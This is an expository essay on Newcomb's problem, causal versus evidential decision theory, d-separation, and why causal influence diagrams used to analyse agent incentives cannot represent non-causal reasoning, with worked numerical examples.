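# Causal influence diagrams and agents that do not reason causally

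## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and two ways to compute expected utility

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision that researchers use to work out what an agent would want to know before it acts and what it would want to influence. These diagrams reflect the view that an action matters only for what it causes. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, philosophers call this view causal decision theory (CDT). Under a rival view, evidential decision theory (EDT), an action also matters for what it reveals. The two theories agree on most everyday choices. The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

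### The two boxes

An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor guessed earlier which it would do, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the guess was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The predictor has been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

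| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The 99% figure comes from the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). Nozick gave no number and wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in his version.

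In both columns of the table, taking two boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing is said to dominate. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Philosophers remain split. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two boxes, 21.3% favoured one, and nearly half favoured neither.

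Newcomb's problem requires a predictor who is right about 99% of the one-boxers and also about 99% of the two-boxers. Being right about 99% of all players is not enough. If 99 players in every 100 take both boxes, somebody who always predicts two-boxing achieves that rate with no skill, and a player's choice carries no information about the opaque box, which is always empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds that nothing else the player knows may change the chance that the prediction is right for either choice. He gives the example of a game-show contestant who remembers that the predictor asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her decision gives her no further evidence, and on Neal's account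 she does not face Newcomb's problem.

### Causal graphs, conditioning and intervention

Learning that something is the case differs from making it the case, and causal graphs give that difference an exact form. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows leads back to where it began. The parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows into it. Its descendants are the nodes one can reach from it by following arrows forwards. Each variable comes with a probability distribution given its parents, and the product of these distributions is the probability of the whole situation:

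P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Conditioning on B means updating probabilities after learning B, so that the probability of A becomes P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). This can change the probabilities of B's causes as well as its effects, because effects are evidence of their causes. Intervening on X, written do(X=x), means setting X to x from outside. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X and keeps the others. In the formula for the joint distribution, it removes the factor for X and substitutes x wherever X appears as a parent.

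The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, where the knob controls the gas, the gas feeds the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. A cook who sees a low flame has reason to think that the knob is set to low, but one who makes a low flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it learns nothing about the knob. In both cases the low flame leaves the meat rare. Intervening on a variable changes beliefs only about its descendants in the graph, whereas conditioning on it can also change beliefs about its causes.

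Probabilities alone do not determine the effect of an intervention. The graphs X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z can fit exactly the same statistics, but setting X affects Z only in the first. The do-operator therefore has no meaning without a specified causal graph, as Everitt and colleagues stress.

### Which variables carry news of which

D-separation is the graphical test for whether one variable can be evidence about another. According to *Theory-independent limits on correlations from generalised Bayesian networks* (2014), Geiger, Verma and Pearl developed it. The test can be built from three small patterns, all of which occur in an example from Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*. The season affects both the rain and the use of a garden sprinkler, rain and sprinkler each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery.

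Rain → wet → slippery is a chain. Rain makes a slippery pavement more likely, but for someone who already knows that the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change the probability that it is slippery. Observing the middle variable, wet, therefore blocks the path between rain and slippery.

Rain ← season → sprinkler is a fork. Rain and the sprinkler don't affect each other, but a running sprinkler is evidence of a dry season, and so of a lower chance of rain. Here too, the two become independent once we know the middle variable, the season.

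Rain → wet ← sprinkler is a collider, so observing the middle variable opens the path instead of blocking it. Suppose the season is fixed, rain and sprinkler each have an independent 30% chance, and the pavement gets wet if and only if at least one of them occurs. With nothing else observed, neither is evidence about the other. The chance that at least one occurred is 51%, so seeing a wet pavement raises the probability of rain to 0.30/0.51, about 59%. Learning that the sprinkler was on then lowers it back to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Observing a descendant of the middle variable, such as somebody slipping, can also open the path.

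A set of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in the set. Two variables are d-separated when the set blocks every path between them. They must then be independent given that set, whatever probabilities are attached to the graph. Otherwise, they are d-connected. D-connected variables usually depend on each other given the set, but not always, because the effects along two paths can cancel exactly.

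### The back-door path in Newcomb's problem

The agent's choice does not cause the prediction, and the prediction does not cause the choice. To draw the problem with causal arrows only, MacDermott and colleagues add a common cause, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two:

Decision ← Predisposition → Prediction → Payoff, together with Decision → Payoff

Two paths connect the decision to the payoff. One is the direct arrow. The other goes backwards from the decision to the predisposition, then forwards through the prediction to the payoff. It is called a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into the decision. This path contains a fork and a chain but no collider, so it is open as long as the agent has observed neither the predisposition nor the prediction. Conditioning on the decision therefore transmits information along both paths. Intervening on the decision cuts the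 arrow from the predisposition to the decision, which leaves only the direct path.

The same analysis applies to Neal's philosophy student. She knows the one fact about herself that the predictor used, and conditioning on it blocks the back-door path at the fork. An agent that could see into the opaque box would block the path at the prediction instead. MacDermott and colleagues note that EDT and CDT both favour taking the two boxes in this transparent version.

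The graph could instead omit the predisposition and have an arrow straight from the decision to the prediction. The probabilities would be the same, so conditioning would give the same answers. But the arrow would not be causal, and treating it as causal would wrongly imply that intervening on the decision affects whether the box contains the million. CDT's formula therefore relies on the graph being causally correct.

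### The two formulas

Let D be the decision, S the prediction (which also fixes whether the opaque box is full) and U the utility, counted here in dollars. EDT ranks actions by expected utility conditional on the action:

E[U | D=d] = Σₛ P(S=s | D=d) · U(d, s)

CDT ranks them by expected utility under an intervention on the action:

E[U | do(D=d)] = Σₛ P(S=s) · U(d, s)

Everitt and colleagues compare the two formulas this way for a hidden state that the action does not affect. The formulas differ in one factor, which is P(S=s | D=d) in the first and P(S=s) in the second. If the agent observes something before it chooses, both formulas also condition on that observation. Philosophers have also stated CDT using conditionals ("if I were to take both boxes, then…") and hypotheses about what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* counts these versions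 as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold. The interpretation of CDT in terms of interventions goes back to a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, which Hitchcock revisits and extends in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

An agent that follows EDT calculates as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

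It takes one box. An agent that follows CDT uses one number for both rows, the chance q that the opaque box is full:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes lead by exactly $1,000 whatever q may be. The agent takes both.

So q drops out of the comparison, but the CDT agent still assigns it a value, which can be odd. Yudkowsky supposes that two-thirds of people take one box. A CDT agent about to take both boxes then puts q at about two-thirds and values its choice at about $668,000. Once it takes its choice into account, it expects $11,000. The earlier estimate costs the agent money in Yudkowsky's variant of the problem, where it faces a 50% tax on its winnings and may pay $900 to avoid it. With q at two-thirds the fee seems worth paying, so the agent takes both boxes and pays. The opaque box is probably empty, in which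 case the agent ends up with $100 instead of the $500 it would have kept without paying the fee. Yudkowsky discusses repairs in which the agent first updates on its own inclination and then recalculates, some of which never settle on an answer.

### How good the predictor has to be

Much less than 99% will do. Write R for the predictor's accuracy. EDT favours one box when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

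which simplifies to R > 0.5005, as Neal shows. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough, because the million is so large beside the thousand. If the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the clear one, the threshold would rise to 55%. At 60% accuracy and the original stakes the EDT figures are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. Nozick presumed that at 60% everybody would take both. Neal thinks that many people would still take one, though he offers no survey to back this up.

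The low threshold makes the problem more realistic. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who predict whether a worker is trustworthy, and spouses who predict whether a partner is faithful. The formulas can also diverge without a predictor, provided that the action is evidence about some state of the world it does not affect, and that this state matters enough to the agent. Yudkowsky describes a parasite that makes people fond of stroking cats. In his example, 20% of those who stroke a certain kitten carry the parasite, against 10% of those who do not, and the kitten is not infected. An EDT agent that badly wants to be free of the parasite does not stroke the kitten, because stroking it would be evidence of infection. A CDT agent strokes the kitten, because doing so does not affect whether the agent is infected. Many people who like the EDT answer in Newcomb's problem dislike it here,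 even though the two cases have the same back-door path.

The two quantities also require different data. MacDermott and colleagues observe that one can estimate the quantity EDT uses by watching similar agents choose and recording their payoffs. Estimating the quantity CDT uses requires an experimenter to assign the choices at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. With a 99% accurate predictor, observation would give averages of about $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers. In the experiment, people assigned both boxes would receive $1,000 more on average than those assigned one.

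Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing which formula it uses, as well as what it believes and wants. Two agents can agree on every probability in Newcomb's problem and value money equally, yet make opposite choices. A record of past behaviour is not much help if it contains only ordinary decisions, because the formulas give the same ranking when no back-door path is open. The difference between the formulas may matter more for software than for people. MacDermott and colleagues argue that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their choices, whereas others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code and weights, so the system might often find that its own action is evidence about what someone else has done.

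## How a causal influence diagram represents a decision, and why nothing flows back from it

Influence diagrams began as a tool for making decisions. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram took the place of awkward decision-tree work. Their *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of their paper from the early 1980s, presents the diagram as a description of a problem that a computer can process and people without technical training can read. Today's causal influence diagrams (CIDs) still treat a decision much as those early diagrams did, so they cannot represent Newcomb's problem.

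### From making decisions to predicting them

Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of a woman choosing a vacation activity. She sees a weather forecast before she has to put down a deposit, and her satisfaction depends on the activity and on the weather:

Weather → Forecast → Activity → Satisfaction, together with Weather → Satisfaction

The arrow from the forecast to the activity is an information link. It shows that she will know the forecast when she chooses, but not what she will choose. Shachter attaches no probabilities to the activity, because the decision maker fully controls it and the analysis is meant to find the best choice. But when a health care provider considers offering a screening test, the patient's later choice of treatment is outside the provider's control, so Shachter draws it as an uncertain event, although it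 is a decision in the patient's own diagram.

The arrow between weather and forecast doesn't have to be causal. An analyst could reverse it and adjust the probabilities to match, and the best activity for each forecast would stay the same, because the woman can change neither the weather nor the forecast. Cause and effect matter only for what her decision can change. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) builds on this idea by defining an influence diagram as causal if the decisions cannot change any variable once that variable's parents have fixed values. Anything a decision can change therefore lies downstream of that decision.

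A diagram can get the probabilities right and still omit an effect of a decision. Suppose someone bets on heads or tails before the toss of a fair coin. The chance of winning is 50% either way, so a diagram containing only the bet and the win fits the probabilities without an arrow between them. But on any given toss one bet wins and the other loses, so Heckerman and Shachter require an arrow from the bet to the win. They let arrows upstream of decisions run in any direction that fits the probabilities. Heckerman writes in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* that the advantage is being able to reason about causes locally, without a causal explanation for every dependency.

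The approach rests on Leonard Savage's decision theory. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter quote his example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be bad. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The act and the state of the egg together determine the outcome, but the act does not affect whether the egg is good or bad. Heckerman and Shachter apply the same separation to people in their 1994 paper, where they consider a gene that causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. They write that anyone who believes this account knows that starting to smoke will not raise her chance of cancer. CDT gives the same answer to this problem, which has the same back-door path as Newcomb's problem.

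Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, required every arrow to be causal, upstream of the decision as well as downstream. They used the diagrams to help a designer predict what a trained system will do, rather than to help somebody decide, a change that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe as inverting the perspective. One example in that paper is a recommender system rewarded for clicks. Its designers want to know whether it could gain clicks by changing its users' opinions, which depends on whether opinions cause clicks.

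An appendix to the 2021 paper shows why the weaker condition is not enough for such questions. Suppose a decision fixes the value of X, and X fixes the agent's utility. In a second diagram, the decision fixes both X and the utility directly. This diagram gives the same probabilities under every policy and satisfies Heckerman and Shachter's condition, but in it, control over X would be worthless to the agent.

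Anyone who uses a causal influence diagram has to assume that the choice it represents gives no evidence about anything the chooser cannot change. A decision analyst's client can judge for herself whether this is true of her own choice. In the newer use, predicting what a machine will do, the user has to assume it about the machine and its situation, and may be wrong.

### The parts of the model

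A CID is a directed graph without cycles and with nodes of three kinds. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the quantities it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. Every arrow stands for a causal relation, and an arrow into a decision node is an information link. Everitt and colleagues introduce the idea in 2019 with a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It aims to improve the person's fitness, which depends on the calories and on how active the person is. The program cannot observe physical activity, but it has a step count from a fitness tracker:

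Activity → Step count → Recommendation → Fitness, together with Activity → Fitness

The graph becomes a model once each variable has a range of possible values and each chance or utility node has a probability distribution given its parents. The decision node has a range of values but no distribution. A policy π supplies the missing piece, namely a probability π(d | pa) for each action d given each combination pa of values of the decision's parents. With a policy in place, the model has a joint distribution:

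P_π(all variables) = π(d | pa) × ∏ P(x | parents of x)

The product runs over every variable except the decision. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes under this distribution.

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues use a more detailed version, the structural causal influence model (SCIM), which has four parts:

- a CID
- a noise variable for each node, standing for whatever the model leaves out
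- a function for each chance or utility node that gives its value from its parents and its noise
- a probability distribution over the noise variables that makes them all independent of each other

The decision node also has a noise variable, but no function determines the decision until the agent selects a policy. The policy is that function, and its inputs are the decision's parents and noise variable. Because this noise is independent of all the rest, the agent can use it only to randomise. A hidden factor can therefore affect both the decision and something else in the world only if its influence on the decision passes through something the agent observes.

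The functions make it possible to answer counterfactual questions, which probabilities under interventions may leave open. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with a lawn and a sprinkler. Suppose the grass is healthy 90% of the time with the sprinkler on and 10% of the time with it off. At least two accounts fit these figures. In the first, 90% of lawns need the water and the other 10% are healthy only without it. In the second, 80% need the water, 10% are always healthy and 10% never are. If a lawn is healthy with the sprinkler on, the chance that it would have been healthy with the sprinkler off is zero on the first account and one in nine on the second. A SCIM can distinguish these accounts but an ordinary CID cannot, and some of the incentive concepts in later sections need a SCIM.

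Both papers concentrate on diagrams with a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so these diagrams can also represent tasks with many steps.

### What the choice of policy cannot change

In any CID with one decision, every variable that is not downstream of the decision has the same distribution under all policies. Everitt et al. (2021) note this in passing, and it follows from the formula for the joint distribution.

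Begin with the variables downstream of the decision, and sum the product over their values, starting with a variable that has no children. Its factor is a probability distribution, so it sums to 1 and drops out. Continue until no downstream variables remain, and then sum over the decision itself. The policy is a probability distribution too, so π(d | pa) also sums to 1 and drops out. For the remaining variables N, this leaves

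P_π(N = n) = ∏ P(x | parents of x), with one factor for each variable in N

The policy no longer appears. Neither does the decision, because any variable with the decision among its parents would be downstream of it.

For the calorie program, this means that the proportion of active users is the same whether it recommends large meals to everybody or to nobody. The result is more controversial when the diagram contains a predictor. If a prediction is not downstream of the decision, it must have the same distribution whether the agent always takes one box or always takes two. The formula assumes that all the other factors stay the same when the policy changes. A predictor who inspected the agent's policy would violate this assumption, because the prediction would change with the policy even though no action had caused the change.

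### Why conditioning and intervening agree

The calorie program has a back-door path from the recommendation through the step count and activity to fitness. Suppose half of the users are active, and the tracker shows a high step count for 80% of active users and 20% of inactive ones. Active users should eat more and inactive users less. The right recommendation yields a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. The program recommends eating more if and only if the step count is high.

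Someone who sees only that the program recommended eating more can infer that there is an 80% probability that the user is active, so E[U | D=more] is 0.8. If an experimenter overrode the program and recommended eating more to everybody, half of the recommendations would be right, so E[U | do(D=more)] is 0.5. Conditioning and intervening give different expected utilities here, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

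The program, however, observes the step count. Given a high count, the user is active with a probability of 80%, and learning the recommendation as well doesn't change that probability, because the recommendation was evidence about the user only through the step count. Conditioning on the recommendation and intervening on it therefore both give an expected utility of 0.8.

The same holds for any CID with a single decision. Take an observation pa that has positive probability and an action d that the policy sometimes takes after it. Conditioning on both means dividing the joint distribution by the probability of both:

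P_π(all variables | d, pa) = [π(d | pa) × ∏ P(x | parents of x)] / [π(d | pa) × P(pa)]

The policy's factor cancels:

P_π(all variables | d, pa) = ∏ P(x | parents of x) / P(pa)

Intervening on the decision removes the policy's factor from the start. Conditioning on the observation then means dividing by its probability under the intervention. The decision's parents are not downstream of it, so that probability is still P(pa), and the result is the same expression. Therefore

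E[U | D=d, pa] = E[U | do(D=d), pa]

D-separation in the graph gives the same answer. Every back-door path starts with an arrow into the decision from one of its parents. That parent is the middle of a chain or fork on the path, and the agent has observed it, so the path is blocked.

If the policy never takes action d after observing pa, conditioning on both is undefined. Letting the policy take every action with a small nonzero probability avoids this problem, and the conditional expectation then equals the interventional one however small that probability is.

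In 2021, Everitt and colleagues used the equality to prove that some optimal policy ignores all irrelevant observations. They write a policy's expected utility first by conditioning on the action and then as a maximum over interventions. That step could fail in a general causal graph.

The equality also settles when the agent should choose. The expected utility of a policy is

E_π[U] = Σ P(pa) × Σ π(d | pa) × E[U | d, pa]

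where the first sum runs over observations and the second over actions. Neither P(pa) nor E[U | d, pa] depends on the policy. The agent can therefore maximise separately for each observation, and gets the same total whether it fixes a whole policy in advance or waits for the observation and then picks the best action. An updateless agent, which chooses a whole policy without first conditioning on what it presently observes, has no reason to depart from the others here.

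EDT, CDT and updateless choice all recommend the same actions in a CID with one decision. The definition of a CID allows only problems in which the choice between CDT's formula and EDT's makes no difference, so it does not favor CDT's.

### Newcomb's problem drawn four ways

Neither paper by Everitt and colleagues includes a diagram of Newcomb's problem, but their definitions determine what one would mean. The payoff depends on the decision and the prediction, so both have an arrow to it. Whoever draws the diagram can then leave the decision and the prediction unconnected, draw an arrow from the decision to the prediction, draw one from the prediction to the decision, or give the two a common cause. In the table, q is the overall probability that the predictor expected one box, and the stakes and the 99% accuracy are the same as in the previous section.

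| Further arrows | Optimal policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Take both boxes | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Decision → Prediction | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Prediction → Decision | Take both boxes, whatever the prediction | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Predisposition → Decision and Predisposition → Prediction | Take both boxes, whatever the predisposition | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

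A diagram with no arrow between the decision and the prediction gets the causal relations right, since neither affects the other, but it also makes them statistically independent. If the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability q, it is right about one-boxers with probability q and about two-boxers with probability 1 − q. These add up to 100%, so they can't both be 99%, as Newcomb's problem requires. Two-boxing is optimal in this diagram, and an EDT agent who believed it would also two-box.

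If a CID of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the decision to the prediction, the model can contain the correct probabilities, and one-boxing is optimal by the same calculation that leads EDT to favour it. But every arrow in a CID stands for a causal relation, and the decision does not cause the prediction. A designer who read incentives off the graph would wrongly conclude that the agent can use its choice to influence what is in the box. The arrow also makes it impossible to represent a version with a transparent box. In that version the agent sees the contents before it chooses, so the graph needs a path from the prediction to the decision. That path and the existing arrow would form a cycle, which a CID does not allow.

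In a CID, an arrow from the prediction to the decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the prediction when it chooses, not that the two tend to match. Two boxes pay $1,000 more whatever the prediction, so the agent takes both. This diagram is correct for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but in the original version the agent doesn't observe the prediction. The modeller also can't stipulate that the decision matches the prediction 99% of the time, because how often they match depends on the policy, and the agent is free to choose any policy.

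**A common cause.** The arrows here are the same as in the graph by MacDermott and colleagues in the previous section. In their graph, the decision was an ordinary variable whose probabilities depended on the agent's predisposition. In a CID, the arrow from the predisposition to the decision means that the agent observes its own predisposition. Suppose the prediction matches the predisposition 99% of the time. An agent that finds itself predisposed to take one box expects $990,000 from taking one box and $991,000 from taking both. An agent predisposed to take both expects $10,000 from taking one and $11,000 from taking both. In either case, the agent expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. Like Neal's philosophy student, it already knows the fact about itself on which the prediction is based.

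Three obvious repairs to the last drawing all fail to produce Newcomb's problem in a CID. The first is to delete the information link. This hides the predisposition from the agent, but it also removes the predisposition's influence on the decision, so the decision and the prediction are independent again, as in the drawing with no arrow between them. The second is to give the decision a probability distribution that depends on the predisposition. This reproduces all the statistics, but it turns the decision into a chance node, like the patient's treatment in the health care provider's diagram, and leaves no policy to optimise. The third is to keep the decision node and let its noise depend on the predisposition, but a SCIM requires independent noise variables.

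Two rules therefore prevent a CID from representing Newcomb's problem. The first, taken from decision analysis, is that arrows into a decision represent observation. The second is that arrows out of a decision must be causal. This rule is stricter than Heckerman and Shachter's older condition, which would permit an arrow from the decision to the prediction. Their condition requires everything a decision can change to be downstream of it, but also allows things the decision cannot change to be downstream.

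Heckerman and Shachter's theory excludes Newcomb's problem at a different point. They assume that if the decision maker believes her decision cannot change a variable, then the variable is probabilistically independent of the decision. A two-boxer believes that her choice cannot change the contents of the opaque box but is excellent evidence about them. Under this assumption, she cannot hold both beliefs.

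### The limitation in the 2019 paper

Everitt and colleagues listed this problem among the limitations of their 2019 paper. They wrote that "CIDs effectively assume that agents follow causal decision theory" because no information flows backwards from decision nodes. They added that their intervention incentives, the forerunner of what they later called value of control, make sense only for agents that reason causally. They noted that not all agents do, citing work by Everitt, Leike and Hutter on sequential versions of evidential and causal decision theory. They thought somebody could possibly develop another theory of incentives for agents that reason in non-causal ways.

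Information does flow backwards from the calorie program's recommendation for an onlooker, who can infer from it that the user is probably active. The program learns nothing from its own recommendation, because it already has the step count. In a CID, an agent's action gives the agent no information about the action's causes, or about their other effects, beyond what the agent has observed.

The claim that CIDs assume CDT is also only partly true. An EDT agent that faces the calorie problem and believes the diagram behaves exactly like a CDT agent, so a prediction of its behaviour from the diagram would be correct. The assumption matters in situations like Newcomb's problem. If a modeller includes only the real causal arrows and gives the agent no observations it lacks, the diagram has no arrow between decision and prediction, and the optimal policy in it is to take both boxes. A CDT agent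 will do so, but an EDT agent that knows about the predictor's accuracy will take one, because it takes into account a dependence that the diagram leaves out. The diagram therefore gives the wrong prediction of the EDT agent's behaviour, although every arrow in it is correct.

The 2021 paper does not repeat the limitation. In its discussion section, Everitt and colleagues mention that their results do not measure how strong an incentive is, that users must know the causal relationships, and that the diagrams struggle to express causal relationships that change over time, but they do not mention decision theory. Yet the assumption is easier to find in the 2021 definitions than in the earlier ones, because a SCIM explicitly requires the noise in the agent's decision to be independent of all other noise.

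## Whether a decision should be treated as an intervention

In a CID, an agent learns nothing about the causes of its decision from making it. A modeller could justify this by arguing that agents should treat their acts as interventions. Critics reply that a choice has causes like any other event, and that an agent who knows this should take it into account.

### Acts as interventions

Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operator, distinguishes between how an observer and the person deciding see the same action. The observer can predict the action from its causes and use it as evidence of them. Pearl thinks the person deciding should compare her options by asking what would happen if she intervened to take each one. If she instead conditioned on each option, she might avoid the doctor to lower the probability that she is ill, since people who see doctors are ill more often than people who don't.

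In 1994, Meek and Glymour formulated the idea in a way that even an advocate of EDT could accept. In their account, agents that reach CDT's and EDT's verdicts both maximise expected utility conditional on the act, but they have different beliefs about how the act arises. An agent that believes it is intervening conditions on an intervention and reaches CDT's verdict, while an agent that thinks its act comes about in the ordinary way reaches EDT's. Reuben Stern, who has worked on an interventionist decision theory, adds that an agent may be unsure whether it is intervening, in which case it should weigh both possibilities.

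In Newcomb's problem it would have to be very sure. The following calculation is not Stern's. Let λ be the probability the agent gives to its act being an intervention, and suppose that which act it chooses is no evidence either way. If the act is not an intervention, the predictor is 99% accurate. One box then leads two by

(1 − λ) × 0.98 × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which is positive unless λ is above about 99.9%. But an agent that is so sure cannot also believe that the predictor is 99% likely to be right about it whichever option it takes, because an act that really comes from outside is independent of the prediction. So an agent that takes the idea of intervention literally has stopped believing the description of the problem.

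A weaker reading avoids this. Barnett's thesis on decision theory for AI systems, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, repeats the philosopher James Joyce's caution that interventions here are best thought of as suppositions. The agent supposes that it takes an action and works out the consequences forwards through the graph, without changing its beliefs about anything else. It can do this while believing that its act has causes. Barnett's rules for drawing the graph even require the agent to believe this in Newcomb's problem, because they attribute any correlation between two variables that don't affect each other to a common cause.

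On the weaker reading, however, the causalist can no longer say that the agent should ignore the back-door path because its act is an intervention. She has to explain why the agent should choose as if its act were an intervention, even when it knows the act is not one.

### Causes the agent does not know

Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a book-length defence of evidential decision theory (EDT). On this view, a predictor's record is evidence about the agent as well as about other people. The agent would infer what is in a stranger's box from the stranger's choice, and needs a reason to treat its own choice differently.

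Neal accepts that choices have causes. He says that a player is free to reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes, but he means "free" in the ordinary sense, which doesn't rule out determinism. He defends CDT by asking what the player would do if she knew the causes. In an example he takes from John Pollock, the predictor bases its prediction on a gene. If a test told the player which variant she had, she would know what was in the opaque box and would take both boxes, whatever the result. Pollock and Neal conclude that she should therefore take both without the test.

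Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, answers that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test. Assuming that this change makes no practical difference means assuming that EDT is wrong. Ahmed is right that the argument is circular if its only support is CDT. Neal needs independent support, which he looks for in cases where nearly everyone shares the causal intuition.

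### Probabilities for one's own options

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi gave another reason for leaving a decision node without probabilities. They held that an agent has no probabilities for the options it is currently choosing between. Spohn's argument starts from betting odds, a standard measure of how strongly someone believes something. If you bet that you will take one box, you gain a reason to take it, so the odds you accept reflect your plans rather than a belief about them. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, since an agent that is already certain it won't take an option can hardly treat that option as open.

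Critics such as Alan Hájek reply that a belief can exist even when bets measure it badly. Most people can say how likely they are to order coffee while still reading the menu. By Neal's method, someone who considers herself typical and knows that 80% of people like her take one box can assign an 80% probability to taking one box herself.

There is also a problem inside CDT. Its formula uses the probability that the opaque box is full. If a is the probability that the agent takes one box, the predictor's accuracy implies

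P(full) = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a) = 0.01 + 0.98a

An agent that accepts the 99% figures and thinks the box is as likely full as empty must assign its own act a probability of a = 0.5. If it assigns no probability to its act, it can't assign one to the contents of the box either. Lacking a probability for the contents does no harm in the standard problem, because P(full) drops out of the comparison between the acts.

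Neal analyses Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem, in which the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box and nothing otherwise, and the clear box is empty. After choosing, but before opening any box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
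|---|---|---|
| One box, back the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, back the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet against | $175 | −$25 |

Whichever prediction was made, each plan that bets on the predictor being right does worse than one of the plans that bet against it. A CDT agent choosing between whole plans will therefore bet against the predictor, but it must still decide how many boxes to take. Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. As the agent leans towards taking two boxes, it comes to think that the predictor expected two, which makes taking one look better. The reverse happens as it leans towards one. Neal imagines the agent using a button to switch back and forth until time runs out, so that its final choice is effectively random. A theory that assigns no probabilities to an agent's own acts cannot describe this process, though Spohn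 and Levi could reply that an agent should not deliberate this way.

Even if they are right, a blank decision node does not favour CDT. EDT's formula uses the probability that the box is full given each act, P(full | D=d), and nowhere uses P(D=d). An agent can hold those conditional probabilities as basic beliefs without any view on how likely it is to do either thing. A decision node with no distribution is therefore compatible with both theories. (Spohn himself later came to defend one box, using graphs that also represent the agent's decision process.)

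### The smoking lesion in numbers

The case that usually counts against EDT is like the smoking gene that Heckerman and Shachter discuss, with a lesion as the common cause of smoking and cancer. Smoking itself is harmless:

Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer → Utility, together with Smoking → Utility

The numbers here are invented, because neither Neal nor Sjölander, whose model of the case appears below, gives any. Half of the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 60% get cancer. Of the rest, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100.

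By these figures, 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of non-smokers do. The chance of cancer is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. Making somebody smoke would not change whether she has the lesion, so under an intervention her chance of cancer is 35% whether or not she smokes.

| | Chance of cancer, conditioning | Value under EDT | Chance of cancer, intervening | Value under CDT |
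|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 50% | −40 | 35% | −25 |
| Abstain | 20% | −20 | 35% | −35 |

EDT appears to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure because the pleasure is evidence of something bad. Neal says that, as far as he knows, everyone, including Ahmed, thinks the person should smoke.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT can agree that she should smoke, if the lesion works by giving people a craving. She notices the craving (the "tickle") before she decides. She can already infer from it that she probably has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence.

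In the example, suppose that 90% of people with the lesion have the craving, compared with 10% of people without it, and that the lesion affects smoking only through the craving. Someone who notices the craving has a 90% chance of having the lesion and so a 55% chance of cancer, whether or not she smokes. EDT gives −45 for smoking and −55 for abstaining, so she smokes.

Observing the craving blocks the back-door path, just as observing the step count does for the calorie program. The tickle defence can therefore also defend CIDs. If agents notice everything through which hidden causes influence their choices, the modeller need not worry about whether they condition or intervene.

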